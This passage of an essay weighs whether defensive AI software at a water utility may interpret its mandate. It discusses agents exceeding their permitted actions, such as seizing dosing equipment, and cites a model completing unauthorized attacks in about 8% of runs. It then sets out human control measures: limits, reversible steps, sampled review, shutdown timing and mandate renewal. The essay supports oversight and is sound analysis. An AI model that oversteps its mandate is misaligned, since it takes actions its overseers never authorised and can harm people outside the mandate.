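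Even then, the software has to do some interpretation. If the mandate covers "suspicious logins", the software has to judge whether a particular login is suspicious, much as Patriot had to judge whether an object was a missile. A mistake can do harm, but at worst the software takes a permitted action at the wrong time. Software that interprets its purpose can go beyond the permitted actions. For example, if the mandate covers only accounts, payments and pumps, and an intruder tampers with the chemicals that disinfect the water, such software might take over the dosing equipment.

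Refusing the software the freedom to interpret its purpose will sometimes lead to harm that it could have prevented. Suppose that over ten years the utility has 60 real attacks and 3,000 false alarms. Three of the real attacks fall outside the mandate, and in one of those three the damage comes before the manager on call can respond. The freedom could therefore prevent at most one disaster in ten years, but the software would have it in all 3,060 incidents. If it misread its purpose disastrously in more than one of them, it would do more harm than good.

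Nobody has shown that current systems are that reliable. In AISI's worst scenarios, GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorized attacks in about 8% of runs even when the scope was clearly stated. A defender's rate could be far lower, but it would have to be about 250 times lower to reach one in 3,060.

The calculation could also change in the software's favor. If attackers became inventive enough that half of all attacks fell outside the mandate, and a third of those did their damage before anyone could respond, ten disasters would be at stake instead of one. The software could then make one disastrous misreading in 306 incidents before it caused more disasters than it prevented. The managers can shift the calculation back by revising the mandate after every surprise and by giving themselves more time to respond. If the town's water takes 90 minutes to get from the treatment plant to the first houses,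 and the manager on call answers within ten, tampering with the chemicals needn't hurt anyone, even if the mandate didn't cover it.

That leaves attacks that are unforeseen and too fast for anyone on call to respond to, in places where the utility has no tank or other buffer. The managers have to either accept some losses from these attacks or trust the software's interpretation. Drexler answers that such surprises should be rare, which seems plausible for a well-prepared organization, but an attacker who knows the mandate will look for these cases.

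### Choices that people can keep

The easiest decision for humans to keep is what to protect. Managers can decide in an ordinary meeting that an hour without water is worse than a day without payments, give the software those values, and revise them after any surprise.

The managers should also use that meeting to set limits on means, scope and time, based on the attackers the utility actually faces. Someone outside the planner has to control the account permissions that enforce those limits. Patriot's generic criteria show the risk of leaving the choice of limits to whoever wrote the standard settings.

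Irreversible acts are harder, because an attack may seem to require one immediately. Often the software can take a temporary step and leave the permanent decision to a person. It can hold a payment instead of canceling it, or disconnect a server from the network instead of erasing it. A few dangers, such as a chlorine gas leak, leave no time even for a temporary step, and plants already handle some of these with automatic shutdowns triggered by a sensor. These shutdowns need a reliable measurement and a narrow rule, but no theory about the intruder. Damaging someone else's computer to stop an attack, however, is irreversible and affects people who never agreed to the mandate, so it should always wait for a person's decision, even if the delay harms the utility.

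Renewal regularly gives the managers a chance to notice whether the software has gained more authority than they intended. They can't read everything it did. If it took 2,000 actions in a month, reviewing them at six minutes each would take 200 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 20 would take two hours. The sample would have an 88% chance of including a mistake if one action in ten was wrong, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred was. The managers should also read the actions that affected the most people and any that came close to a limit.

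Humans also need to be able to end a mandate early. Columbus suggests that companies measure how quickly they can shut down their own agents. If a defensive agent works as fast as the attacking ones, it could run another 150 commands during a six-minute shutdown.

Managers who must renew the current mandate at the end of each month will sign every time if the alternative is leaving the utility unprotected. They can refuse if, when the mandate lapses, the defense falls back to an older, narrower playbook that the staff have practiced using.
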